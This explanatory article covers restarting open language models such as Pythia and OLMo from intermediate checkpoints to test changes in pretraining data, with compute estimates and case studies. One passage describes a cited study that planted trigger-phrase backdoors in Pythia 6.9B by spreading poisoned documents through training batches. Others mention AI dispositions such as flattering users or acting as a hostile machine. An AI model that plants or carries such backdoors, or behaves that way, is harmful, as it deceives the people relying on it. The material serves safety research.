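# Testing a change in pretraining data by restarting an open language model from an early checkpoint

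## What it means to branch a training run

Branching a training run is a way to test how different training data would have affected a language model. A researcher takes a saved copy of a partly trained model, changes the data from that point on, continues training, and compares the result with a model trained on the original data throughout. The method needs a model suite, a family of open models whose developers publish partly trained copies along with the training data and code. Examples include Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and the models of the LLM360 project.

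The direct way to answer the same question is to train a second model on the changed data from the first step, which takes a full training run. A branch takes less compute because the early part of the run is already done and anyone can download the result. But a branch has an unavoidable flaw, because the model starts the experiment with whatever it learned from the unchanged data.

### The parts of a training run

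Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of general text. The model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. At each training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, for 143,000 steps each. Each batch contained 2,097,152 tokens, so each model trained on about 300 billion tokens.

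A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one step of its training. The Pythia developers saved one every 1,000 steps, plus a handful near the start, and a few lines of code can load any of them by name. The model card of EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* shows how to load "step3000", which is about 2% of the way through training. The final checkpoint is "step143000".

Weights are enough to run a checkpoint, but an exact restart of its training takes more. Like most language models, Pythia trained with an algorithm called Adam, which does not apply the raw gradient. For each weight *w* with gradient *g* it keeps two running averages and computes the update from them:

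*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Adam also rescales *m* and *v* slightly during the first steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Pythia's settings were β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so *m* averages over roughly the last ten steps and *v* over roughly the last twenty. These averages, two extra numbers for every weight, make up the optimizer state. If a restart doesn't restore this state, its first updates will differ from those the original run would have made.

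The remaining symbol, η, is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. It follows a learning-rate schedule, rising at the start of the run and then falling over a long period. In Pythia it falls along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its peak at the last step. Two thousand steps on new data can therefore change a model a lot or hardly at all, depending on where in the schedule they come. Many newer runs also end with midtraining, a stage on selected data, usually with a falling learning rate. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on instructions, example answers and preferences.

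### What a branch estimates

The branch point is the checkpoint from which the run with changed data starts. The branch fraction, *f*, is the share of the planned training tokens that the model has already been trained on at that point. Since every Pythia step uses the same number of tokens, *f* is the step number divided by 143,000. Training from scratch has *f* = 0.

To branch a training run, the researcher loads the weights and optimizer state at fraction *f*, replaces the original data with the changed data from the next batch on, keeps the rest of the recipe the same, and continues training. This run is the treated arm. The control arm continues from the same checkpoint on the original data. The researcher can rerun it or save compute by using the released model, which was trained on that data. The training before the branch point is the two arms' shared prefix.

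Let *S* stand for a model's score on some test, say the share of harmful requests that it refuses. The branched effect is the difference between the arms:

*E*(*f*) = *S*(treated from *f*) − *S*(control)

The researcher usually wants a different number, the from-scratch effect *E*(0), which is the same difference when the data change from the first step. A branch delivers *E*(*f*) as a stand-in for it, and the approximation error is *E*(0) − *E*(*f*). With the same control in both terms, the control drops out:

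*E*(0) − *E*(*f*) = *S*(treated from 0) − *S*(treated from *f*)

So the error is the difference between two treated models, the branch and the from-scratch model it was supposed to make unnecessary. Measuring it requires both models, so a researcher has to do this where both runs are affordable, most likely at a small model size, or else argue from other evidence that the error is small.

At *f* = 1 no changed data remain, so *E*(1) = 0 and the error is the whole effect. For earlier branches, the error depends on the change and the test. The simplest guess, though there is no good reason to trust it, is that the effect is proportional to the share of training left for the changed data, so *E*(*f*) = (1 − *f*)*E*(0). A branch at 0.1 would then miss a tenth of the effect, and dividing the measured effect by 0.9 would correct the error. But late data may have a more than proportional effect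 because the model saw them recently, or a less than proportional one because the learning rate is low by then, and some things that a model learns early may be hard to change later. The error can even have the opposite sign from *E*(0), if a late change has a larger effect than the same change made from the start.

*E*(*f*) is well defined only once two more quantities are fixed, the dose and the horizon. The dose is the number of changed or added tokens that the treated arm trains on, and it can be far smaller than the length of the branch. If the change affects one document in a thousand, a branch of 100 billion tokens has a dose of roughly 100 million. The horizon is how far past the branch point both arms train before they are compared, and it need not reach the planned end of training. A researcher short of money can branch at 0.1 and stop at 0.3, using the released checkpoint at 0.3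 as the control, but the result is then an effect on a partly trained model.

### Between training from scratch and fine-tuning

Branched runs fall between two familiar kinds of experiment. A branch at *f* = 0 is training from scratch. A branch near *f* = 1 is close to continued training of a finished model, which is by far the most common way to study the effect of data because it needs only the final weights and little computation. The two still differ, since continued training adds tokens beyond the planned end, often with a fresh learning-rate schedule, while a late branch replaces the last tokens of the plan. Branches at 0.1 and 0.9 use the same code and files, but they give very different evidence about changing the data from the first token, because the branch at 0.1 spends nine tenths of training on the changed data and the branch at 0.9 spends one tenth.

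That difference matters most to people who study a model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to refuse dangerous requests, flatter its users, or act like a hostile science-fiction machine when someone addresses it as an AI. Proposals in this area are often about pretraining as a whole. A developer who wanted to remove a class of documents from the corpus, or add stories about well-behaved AI systems, would do so from the start, so training a finished model for a few thousand more steps does not test that policy.

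Pretraining may also have effects that later training hides but does not remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI systems in the corpus shapes a model's conduct, cites work by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which models given further training moved back towards the tendencies they had from pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. In the study's own experiments, adding documents that portray AI favourably improved the models' alignment scores, and the advantage persisted through post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites a hypothesis from Marks and colleagues (2026) that would explain such results, namely that a model learns many personas during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. The same paper lists several studies in which earlier exposure to data made its effect harder to undo by fine-tuning,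 or made safety measures more robust. If this holds generally, a late branch underestimates how well a disposition survives further training, which is the property safety researchers care about.

But not all the evidence favours early changes. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that adding documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout, rather than the roughly one-tenth expected if the benefit were proportional to the length of the change. The case for an early branch therefore depends on other outcomes, where a late start and a full-length change give different results.

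### The pronoun experiment on Pythia

The first full example of the method came with the Pythia suite. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how the frequency of gendered words in the training text affects a model's gender bias. They repeated part of their own training, changing only that frequency, because two different corpora would have differed in many other ways.

For the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues took the checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, which is the last 7%. They resumed training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion model only, they also ran a longer version that started 63 billion tokens before the end, covering the last 21%. In the terms above, the branch fractions are 0.93 and 0.79,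 or roughly steps 133,000 and 113,000. The released models served as controls, so the pronouns were the only planned difference between the arms. Keeping the order mattered because, as they note, earlier work had suggested that data order can affect how biased a model turns out.

The change went in only one direction, so the treated models trained on an unbalanced corpus, with few remaining uses of "he" and related pronouns. This affects how to interpret the scores.

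The team used two tests, which they had to adapt for models that generate text. WinoBias consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model is asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The model's answer is the pronoun it gives the higher probability, and the score is the share of answers that match the stereotype (here, "her"). A score of 1 means every answer matches the stereotype, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that are two versions of the same text, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped version the higher probability.

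On WinoBias, the treated models gave fewer stereotyped answers than their controls at every size the team plotted, which was all but the smallest. The effect grew with size. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the retraining moved the score past neutral, from a lean towards the stereotypes to a lean against them. On CrowS-Pairs, bias fell at all four sizes, again most clearly in the larger models, which had also been more biased to begin with. The authors suggest that larger models learn the link between occupations and pronouns more thoroughly and so respond more strongly when it changes. General language ability hardly suffered, judging by LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

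It is harder to tell how much of this is a loss of stereotypes. A model that simply favoured feminine pronouns everywhere would answer "her" each time, which matches the stereotype for librarians but not for movers. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 0.5, the same as an unbiased model. The 6.9-billion model scored below 0.5, which a blanket preference alone would not produce, but for the other models the adapted score doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models' bias was changing or the test is unreliable. *Rewriting History* (2025) offers some reassurance, since it swapped pronouns at intermediate stages of a newer model's pretraining and found less bias for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

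Only the 1.4-billion-parameter model has two branch points, so it provides the experiment's only hint of how *E*(*f*) varies with *f*. Both branches lowered the bias on both tests. The authors do not compare the two branches, and with only one run of each, a small gap could be chance. The longer branch had three times the dose and also started at a higher learning rate. On Pythia's cosine schedule, the rate is about 19% of its peak at *f* = 0.79 and about 11% at *f* = 0.93, so a gap between the branches could not be attributed to dose or learning rate alone. Both treated versions of this model are public, as EleutherAI's *pythia-intervention-1.4b-deduped* and Hugging Face's page *pythia-intervention-long-1.4b-deduped* (2023), so anyone can run more tests to improve the comparison without training a model. In its card for the first, EleutherAI warns against using it for anything except the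 study of pronouns.

The experiment is convincing evidence that branching works. Restarting from a saved checkpoint with one feature of the data changed shifted behaviour in the expected direction at several model sizes, with the finished original as the control. This happened even though the weights had very little room to move. The last 7% of the tokens account for only about 1.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last 21% for about 5%.

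This result provides little evidence about early branches. Nobody trained a Pythia model from scratch on the altered pronouns, so *E*(0) and the approximation error at both branch points are unknown. The models also trained on a deduplicated corpus of 207 billion tokens for about one and a half passes. Both branches began during the second pass, when the models had already seen every text once with its original pronouns. By contrast, at *f* = 0.1 the learning rate is still about 98% of its peak, and a model branched there would first see about 177 billion of the 207 billion tokens in their altered form.

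## Which early checkpoints exist and can be restarted

An exact branch needs the weights, optimizer state, data order and training code of the original run. All the suites below include weights from partway through training. Early optimizer states are harder to find, and their documentation is sometimes out of date.

In the table, "unconfirmed" marks details that need to be checked in the developers' repositories before planning a branch. The rows for the LLM360 models (Amber, Crystal and K2) are the least certain, and their figures are approximate.

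| Suite | Sizes | Total tokens | Earliest checkpoints | Spacing | Data order | Early optimizer state | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300B | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512 | 1,000 steps | Published | All 154 steps for the 1B model and at least one 31M run; check other sizes | GPT-NeoX |
| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | 2T to 3T | Step 1,000 | 1,000 steps | Published | Files listed, but a user reported trouble loading them | OLMo |
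| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T to 6T | For the 1B model, steps 0 and 10,000; a rerun adds step 1,000 | Described as 1,000 steps; apparently 10,000 early in the 1B run | Data and configurations published | Unconfirmed | OLMo, OLMo-core |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.5T to 6T | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Data and scripts published | Unconfirmed | OLMo-core |
| Amber | 7B | 1.3T | About 3.5B tokens | About 3.5B tokens (360 checkpoints) | Published in chunks | Unconfirmed | Published |
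| Crystal | 7B | 1.4T | About 10B tokens | About 10B tokens (143 checkpoints) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Published |
| K2, K2-V2 | 65B, 70B | 1.4T, 12T | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Published |

### Pythia

EleutherAI's model card for *pythia-6.9b* lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. The closely spaced early ones, from step 0 (the untrained model) to step 512, are of little use as restart points. Step 512 is only 0.36% of the way through training, so restarting there saves almost no compute compared with starting from step 0. The learning rate is also still rising at that point.

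The data order is easy to recover. In the project's README, Biderman and colleagues link to the tokenized training text in its original order and to a tool that shows the data used in any range of steps. A researcher can therefore find the batches that follow a branch point and edit only the documents relevant to the experiment. Each batch has to stay at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens so that the step numbers still match the data.

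Most optimizer states used to be available only by email request. According to a copy of the README from March 2025, only those from the final step could be downloaded, because the files were large and demand was expected to be low. A full-precision copy of the weights plus Adam's two averages takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 82 gigabytes for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and nearly 13 terabytes for all 154 of its checkpoints.

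The complete training state is now available for part of the Pythia suite. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes a repository with this state for the 1-billion-parameter model at each of the 154 saved steps, including Adam's averages. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes the same for a 31-million-parameter model. These files are in the format of GPT-NeoX, the library that trained the suite, and are separate from the more popular Hugging Face versions, which contain only weights.

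Coverage of the other sizes is less clear. The two largest models have repositories in the same format, EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-6.9b-v1* (2023) and EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1*, but a user has opened a discussion titled "Missing files?" on the second. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned independent note, reports that many optimizer files are now public but that their naming and coverage are inconsistent. The files sampled for the note also contained the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators, both of which an exact restart needs.

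According to the same note, having all the files doesn't prove that a run can be continued exactly. The note's proposed test is a replay, which means restarting from a saved state, training for one step, and checking that the loss and the resulting state match the original. Pythia allows this at the start of training because steps 0, 1 and 2 were all saved. Later, the nearest saved state is 1,000 steps away, so a replay has to run that far or rely on the published loss curves. On different hardware, small numerical differences are likely even if every file is correct.

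Pythia's repository names have also changed. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*, the address for the 14-million-parameter model held a version trained on the deduplicated corpus until 27 February 2026 and now holds the version trained on the standard corpus. A researcher who restarted an old download on the standard data would accidentally change the whole corpus.

Three of the older models, whose names end in "v0", were trained with batches twice as large as those of the newer models, so their checkpoints labeled "step1000" were saved after only 500 weight updates. The labels still match the newer models by token count. Recording the exact version of every downloaded file avoids most of this confusion.

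Researchers who want more than one starting model can use PolyPythias, an extension that repeats the five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters with nine other random seeds each. Each seed has its own data order, and EleutherAI's page for *pythia-160m-seed1* describes how to rebuild that order from published index files. Restarting several of these runs would show whether a data effect depends on the particular starting weights and data order.

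### OLMo and LLM360

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three generations of OLMo. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first generation, reports that each model was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. Ai2's *Open Language Model* reports over 500 intermediate checkpoints per model, one for every 1,000 steps.

For the first generation of OLMo models, Ai2 listed a directory for each checkpoint, with separate files for the weights, optimizer and training state, and documented how to resume training from them. But rahuln (2025) reported in a GitHub issue, *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*, that the files listed for the 7-billion-parameter model did not seem to work with the training code. This is only one user's report, so the files may still be usable, but it is a good reason to check that a checkpoint loads before paying for a run.

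According to the README of Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, OLMo 2 checkpoints are available "at minimum every 1000 training steps", in both Ai2's own format and Hugging Face format. This could mean that the gaps between checkpoints are never longer than 1,000 steps or that they are never shorter. The second reading seems more likely, based on the 1-billion-parameter model. When Ai2 later published a denser set of early checkpoints for that model, only those at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 were also in the official Hugging Face repository. Optimizer states are more likely to be in the checkpoints in Ai2's own format, since the Hugging Face files are meant for running a model.

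Choosing a control is more complicated for OLMo 2 than for Pythia because Ai2 finishes an OLMo 2 run with midtraining. The checkpoint list in *OLMo-core*, Ai2's newer training library, also includes averaged weights for the 32-billion-parameter model. An averaged model is not the endpoint of any single run, so it is not an exact control for a branch trained to the last step. The last checkpoint before midtraining is a simpler control. To use the final averaged model instead, the researcher has to put the treated model through midtraining and averaging as well.

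The Olmo 3 models are also released openly, with their full training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, according to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects post by a member of the team. In its card for the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 names a training script whose filename ends in "pretrain-1". The number suggests that pretraining used more than one configuration. If so, a branch needs the configuration that was in use at its starting step.

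Biderman and colleagues name Amber and K2-65B, both from LLM360, among the projects that Pythia inspired. Amber has the most convenient layout for an early branch because its developers divided the corpus into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each. The data that follow a given checkpoint are therefore the later chunks. Without the optimizer state, though, a restart would still be only approximate.

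Another EleutherAI release, the *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, may suit research on safety data better than any of these. It comes from a project that studied whether filtering dangerous technical material out of pretraining data prevents a model from learning it. EleutherAI published checkpoints from the suite in GPT-NeoX format, with optimizer states, to allow further training. A researcher would still need to check which training steps the checkpoints cover.

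### Converting steps to branch fractions

Checkpoint names usually contain a step number, which means little without the length of the run. If *s* is the step, *b* the number of tokens per step and *T* the planned total, the branch fraction is

*f* = *s* · *b* / *T*

OLMo 2 checkpoint names also include the token count, so for "stage1-step10000-tokens21B" the researcher only has to divide 21 billion by the run's total token count. The next table applies the formula to several runs, using rounded values. The OLMo totals leave out midtraining and any later stage; including them would lower the fractions slightly.

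| Run | Tokens per step | Total tokens | *f* at step 1,000 | *f* at step 10,000 | Step at *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2.1M | 300B | 0.7% | 7% | 14,300 |
| OLMo 1 7B | 4.4M | 2.5T | 0.18% | 1.8% | 56,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1M | 4T | 0.05% | 0.5% | 191,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2M | 3.9T | 0.11% | 1.1% | 93,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2M | 5.9T | 0.07% | 0.7% | 141,000 |

Pythia and OLMo 2 1B use batches of the same size, so at step 10,000 both have trained on 21 billion tokens. That is 7% of Pythia's run but about 0.5% of OLMo 2 1B's. An experiment described only as "branched at step 10,000" could therefore have started moderately early in training or almost from scratch.

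At *f* = 0.1, OLMo 2 1B has trained on 400 billion tokens, more than any Pythia model is trained on in total. Two branches at the same fraction can thus start from models trained on very different amounts of text. If a disposition forms after a fixed number of tokens, a branch at 0.1 might start before that point in Pythia and long after it in OLMo. The fraction is the better guide if the disposition instead forms at a fixed point in the learning-rate schedule. A report of a branched run should give both the fraction and the token count, since nobody can assume in advance which of them matters.

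Checkpoint spacing does little to limit the choice of branch point. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 0.7% of the run apart, so the nearest one to any chosen fraction is at most 0.35% of the run away. Amber's are about 0.28% apart, which puts *f* = 0.1 at roughly the thirty-sixth of its 360 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, gaps of 10,000 steps are half a percent of the run. Denser checkpoints help only if the experiment concerns a brief event near the start of training.

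### Restarting without the optimizer state

When only the weights are available, the cheapest remedy is to let Adam build a new optimizer state. Without precautions, this gives the model a jolt. The averages *m* and *v* start at zero, and Adam compensates by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at the *t*-th step after the restart. After the first batch, the corrected averages are exactly *g* and *g*², and (ignoring the tiny ε) the update becomes

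η · *g* / √(*g*²) = ±η

Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full learning rate, however small that gradient is. In the middle of an ordinary run, updates are usually smaller because *m* averages gradients that partly cancel. If a weight's gradients were pure noise around zero, the typical size of *m* relative to a single gradient would be

√((1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁)) ≈ 0.23

for β₁ = 0.9. The first update after a fresh restart would then be more than four times its usual size, for all the weights at once.

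A short warm-up prevents this. The researcher starts with a learning rate near zero and raises it over the first steps to the original schedule's value at the branch point. It shouldn't return to the peak, since that would change the training recipe along with the data. How long the warm-up must be depends mainly on β₂. At Pythia's value of 0.95, the batches since the restart would carry 99% of the weight in a normally accumulated *v* after about 90 steps, so one or two hundred steps should be enough. A hundred steps are 210 million tokens, or 0.07% of a Pythia run. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default in other software, the same calculation gives about 4,600 steps.

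The researcher can also rebuild the averages without changing the weights, by setting the learning rate to zero, feeding the model the last hundred or so batches before the branch point, and then switching to the scheduled rate. The averages should be close to their proper size, but they won't exactly match the original state, because the original run computed those gradients while its weights were still changing. This takes about as much compute as the warm-up and lets the branch begin at the planned learning rate.

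These remedies follow from Adam's update rule, but the rule alone isn't enough to predict how much of the disturbance remains in a large model. A researcher can test this by restarting on the original data and comparing the loss with the published curve. Rounding may also cause some of the difference. Pythia's developers trained in mixed precision, which keeps a more precise copy of the weights for updates. In the GPT-NeoX format, that copy is normally in the optimizer files, so a restart from the Hugging Face weights begins with rounded values.

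If a run restarts with a fresh state, the released model is no longer a clean control. It didn't go through the restart, so any lasting disturbance from restarting would be counted as part of the effect of the data change. The control has to be a second run that restarts in the same way and continues on the original data.

### Rerunning the start of training

The more thorough remedy is to train from step 0 to the branch point on the original data and save the complete state there. For a branch at step 10,000, this takes roughly 0.5% of the full run's compute for OLMo 2 1B and 7% for Pythia. At *f* = 0.1, it takes a tenth of the full run's compute in any suite.

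Rerunning the start of training to reach a very early branch point takes little computation, but it cancels the main advantage of branching if there is only one treated arm. Rerunning the first 10% and then training that arm for the remaining 90% takes as much computation as training it from scratch on the changed data, which would measure *E*(0) directly. A rerun makes sense when several arms share it, when the arms stop well before the planned end, or when the question is about a change that begins partway through training.

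Ai2 has already done such a rerun for OLMo 2 1B, after the official model was finished, and released checkpoints from every thousandth step up to 37,000 as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. Ai2 started from the official step 0 and used the same architecture, but the weights differ slightly from those of the official run because large-scale training is not fully deterministic. The model card has instructions for loading the weights but does not mention optimizer states. The checkpoints also stop too early for many purposes. The last one is at about 78 billion tokens, less than 2% of the full run, so there are none near 5% or 10%.

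Rerunning training with closely spaced checkpoints is more useful when something changes quickly. For a short period early in training, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model does worse than random guessing at working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The official checkpoints are too far apart to show when this happens. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, trained a new copy of the model for 10,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 steps up to step 3,000, and every 200 after that. The new copy did worst at step 2,850.

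They also compared their copy's loss with the official model's on text that neither had trained on. At step 1,000 the losses differed by 0.287, a large gap. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, one model's average probability (geometric mean) for the correct token was about a third higher than the other's. From step 2,000 onward the gap was at most 0.056, or about 6% by the same measure. The copy soon caught up with the original in general quality, although a similar loss doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on a particular test.

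Their model is a new one, trained with much the same recipe but its own random seed, so the official Pythia-160M could serve only as a rough control for a branch from it. A rerun made for branching should save optimizer states along with the weights, and the control should start from the same files. The rerun also needs the learning-rate schedule for the full 143,000 steps. If the researcher sets the training length to only 10,000 steps, the cosine curve will reach its minimum at the branch point, and training on the changed data will start with a learning rate about a tenth of what it should be.

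## What an early branch saves

Training compute is almost proportional to the number of tokens, so the cost of a branch is simple to work out in units of one full run. A treated arm that starts from scratch costs 1. A treated arm that starts at branch fraction *f* costs 1 − *f*. For *K* treated arms, with the released model as the control, the totals are

from scratch: *K*

branched: *K*(1 − *f*)

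Rerunning the control adds 1 to the from-scratch total and 1 − *f* to the branched total, so the totals become *K* + 1 and (*K* + 1)(1 − *f*). With or without the rerun, branching saves a fraction *f* of the compute for any number of arms.

Branching a single arm 10% of the way through training takes 0.9 of a full run, so it saves 0.1 of a run compared with training that arm from scratch. The saving can look larger if the comparison is with training both a treated model and a control from scratch, which takes two full runs. Most of that difference comes from not having to train a control, and a from-scratch experiment can avoid that too. A researcher can start from Pythia's released step 0, follow the original data order with the changes made, and use the released final model as the control.

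Reusing a published training recipe also saves the compute that went into developing it, whether the new run starts at step 0 or at step 100,000. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that 68.5% of the pretraining GPU hours for Ai2's Olmo 3 models went into development, such as failed runs and trial data mixtures, rather than the final runs.

### Three treated arms on Pythia 6.9B

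The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program computes the gradient. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.24 × 10²² FLOP

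GPU hours are more useful for planning, but they depend on the hardware and software. *Alignment Pretraining* reports about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU for each of its 6.9-billion-parameter runs on 550 billion tokens. Scaling that figure down to Pythia's 300 billion tokens gives roughly 10,900 H100 hours for a full run. The hours in the following table are estimated the same way.

| Design with three treated arms | Full runs | FLOP | H100 hours (estimate) | Saving |
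|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 3.00 | 3.7 × 10²² | 32,700 | none |
| Branch at step 14,000 (*f* = 0.098) | 2.71 | 3.4 × 10²² | 29,500 | 3,200 hours |
| Branch at step 71,000 (*f* = 0.497) | 1.51 | 1.9 × 10²² | 16,500 | 16,200 hours |

A rerun control would add about 10,900 hours to the from-scratch design, 9,800 to the early branch and 5,500 to the halfway branch.

The conversion implies that each GPU performs about 316 trillion operations per second, which is close to what other runs achieve. *LinMix* (2026), a study of data mixtures, reports using 1,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia's closely related GH200 to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens, which implies 314 trillion operations per second. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes 400 trillion in its own cost estimate, and at that speed a full Pythia run would take about 8,600 GPU-hours.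 The original run took Biderman and colleagues 33,500 GPU-hours on the older, slower A100.

The table shows the main difficulty with early branches, which is that an earlier branch is a closer substitute for training from scratch but saves less compute. The branch at step 14,000 saves 3,200 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the total. At $2 per GPU hour, the price that *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* uses, that is about $6,400 out of $65,000. In return, the researcher gives up a direct measurement of *E*(0) and accepts an approximation error of unknown size. The branch at step 71,000 saves half the money, but its model spends half of its training on unchanged data.

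Checking the error also uses up some of the saving. Suppose the researcher first tests the method on the 410-million-parameter model, with one treated run from scratch and one branched at 0.1. Biderman and colleagues report 2,540 A100 hours for a full run at that size, and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), which retrained the smaller Pythia models, reports 2,730. The two test runs would take about 5,000 A100 hours, or roughly 1,600 H100 hours if the ratio between the two chips is the same as for the larger model. That is half of what the early branch saves at 6.9 billion parameters, and the error may be different at that size.

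For a few arms that run to the planned end of training, branching 10% of the way through usually isn't worthwhile, because it saves only 10% of each arm's compute. A researcher who has compute for the other 90% should try hard to find the rest. An early branch makes more sense when the arms stop well before the end, or when many of them share a prefix that someone has to rebuild.

### Stopping before the end

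Let *h* be the horizon as a share of the full run. A branched arm then costs *h*. An arm that starts from scratch and reaches the same step costs *f* + *h*, so the share that branching saves is

*f* / (*f* + *h*)

When *f* = 0.1, branching saves half the compute if *h* = 0.1 and 91% if *h* = 0.01. A short horizon therefore makes even a very early branch worthwhile, as long as the suite has a checkpoint at the stopping point to use as the control.

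In the pronoun experiment in *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni and colleagues changed OLMo 2 1B's training data between steps 5,500 and 6,000. They branched about 0.3% of the way through the planned 4 trillion tokens, so running a branch to the end would have saved almost no compute. Because they stopped after 500 steps, each arm took a twelfth of the compute needed to reach step 6,000 from step 0. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they used branches of 150 steps.

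Short arms also make it practical to repeat runs. Nadkarni and colleagues found that retraining from the same state on the same batches gave different results each time, which they attribute to noise from distributing the work across GPUs. So they trained three to five copies of each arm, including the one on the original data. Comparing one treated model with one released checkpoint gives no estimate of this noise.

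Safety researchers have used short branches for the same reason. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only after a trigger phrase. They trained many models from scratch for their main experiment. Full pretraining was too expensive for comparing ways of spreading the malicious documents through the data, so for that they restarted Pythia 6.9B at step 71,000. They varied the share of malicious documents in a batch and how often such batches appeared. Nine combinations of 100 steps each come to 0.6% of a full run, or about 70 H100 hours by the estimate above. The longer follow-ups, with at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, would take about 130 hours each.

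For the OLMo models, stopping early is often the only choice that fits the compute budget. The following estimates use measured GPU hours where they exist. The full-run figure for Olmo 3 7B is the 246,513 hours that Morrison and colleagues report for everything from pretraining to the first round of instruction training, so it slightly overstates the hours for pretraining alone. The OLMo 2 1B row is scaled up from a shorter run that took 2,880 hours for 210 billion tokens.

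| Model | Full run | Branch at 0.1, run to the end | 1% of the run | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 10,900 | 9,800 | 110 | 76 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 55,000 | 49,000 | 550 | 29 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 247,000 | 222,000 | 2,500 | 175 |

*All figures are H100 hours.*

A university group with one server of eight H100s would need more than three years to train a branch of Olmo 3 7B from 10% of the way through pretraining to the end. It could train an arm for 1% of the run in about 13 days, or for 1,000 steps in less than a day. Six 1,000-step arms, three treated and three control, would take about 1,050 GPU hours in total, or $2,100 at the price above. At 32 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues put pretraining at about 1.05 million GPU hours, so even 1% of the run would take around 10,500 GPU hours.

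Branching early saves compute but limits what the experiment can show. The branch ends while the learning rate is still high, so it is harder to compare with a finished model. An experiment on 500 steps of data also measures only what those steps contributed. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the model's accuracy on such facts fell but stayed at least 30 percentage points above a simple guessing strategy. They suggest that earlier batches may explain part of the remaining accuracy.

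Post-training can also take far more compute than the branch itself. Morrison and colleagues report using 4,169 GPU hours to turn the shared 7-billion-parameter base into the Instruct model, and 10,046 for the version that reasons at length before answering. Both figures are small compared with a full pretraining run, but even the smaller one is about 24 times the 175 GPU hours needed for a 1,000-step branch. A researcher who wants to know how a short change affects a finished assistant would use most of their compute on post-training, unless a much smaller recipe is good enough.

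### Many arms from a rebuilt prefix

A researcher who has to rebuild the prefix spends *f* on it once, before starting any arm. With *K* treated arms and a control, all of horizon *h*, the total is *f* + (*K* + 1)*h*. Training every arm separately from step 0 would take (*K* + 1)(*f* + *h*), so sharing the prefix saves *K* · *f*, which becomes large with dozens of short arms.

The official early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B were too far apart for Nadkarni and colleagues, so they had to rebuild the prefix by training the model from scratch for 10,000 steps and saving it every 500. To study how the model learns facts, they tested four versions of the data at two points in training, with five runs per combination, for a total of 40 runs of 500 steps each. The prefix and these runs took 30,000 steps altogether. Training all 40 runs from step 0, half to step 2,000 and half to step 3,000, would have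 taken 100,000. They also used the prefix for their other experiments on the same model.

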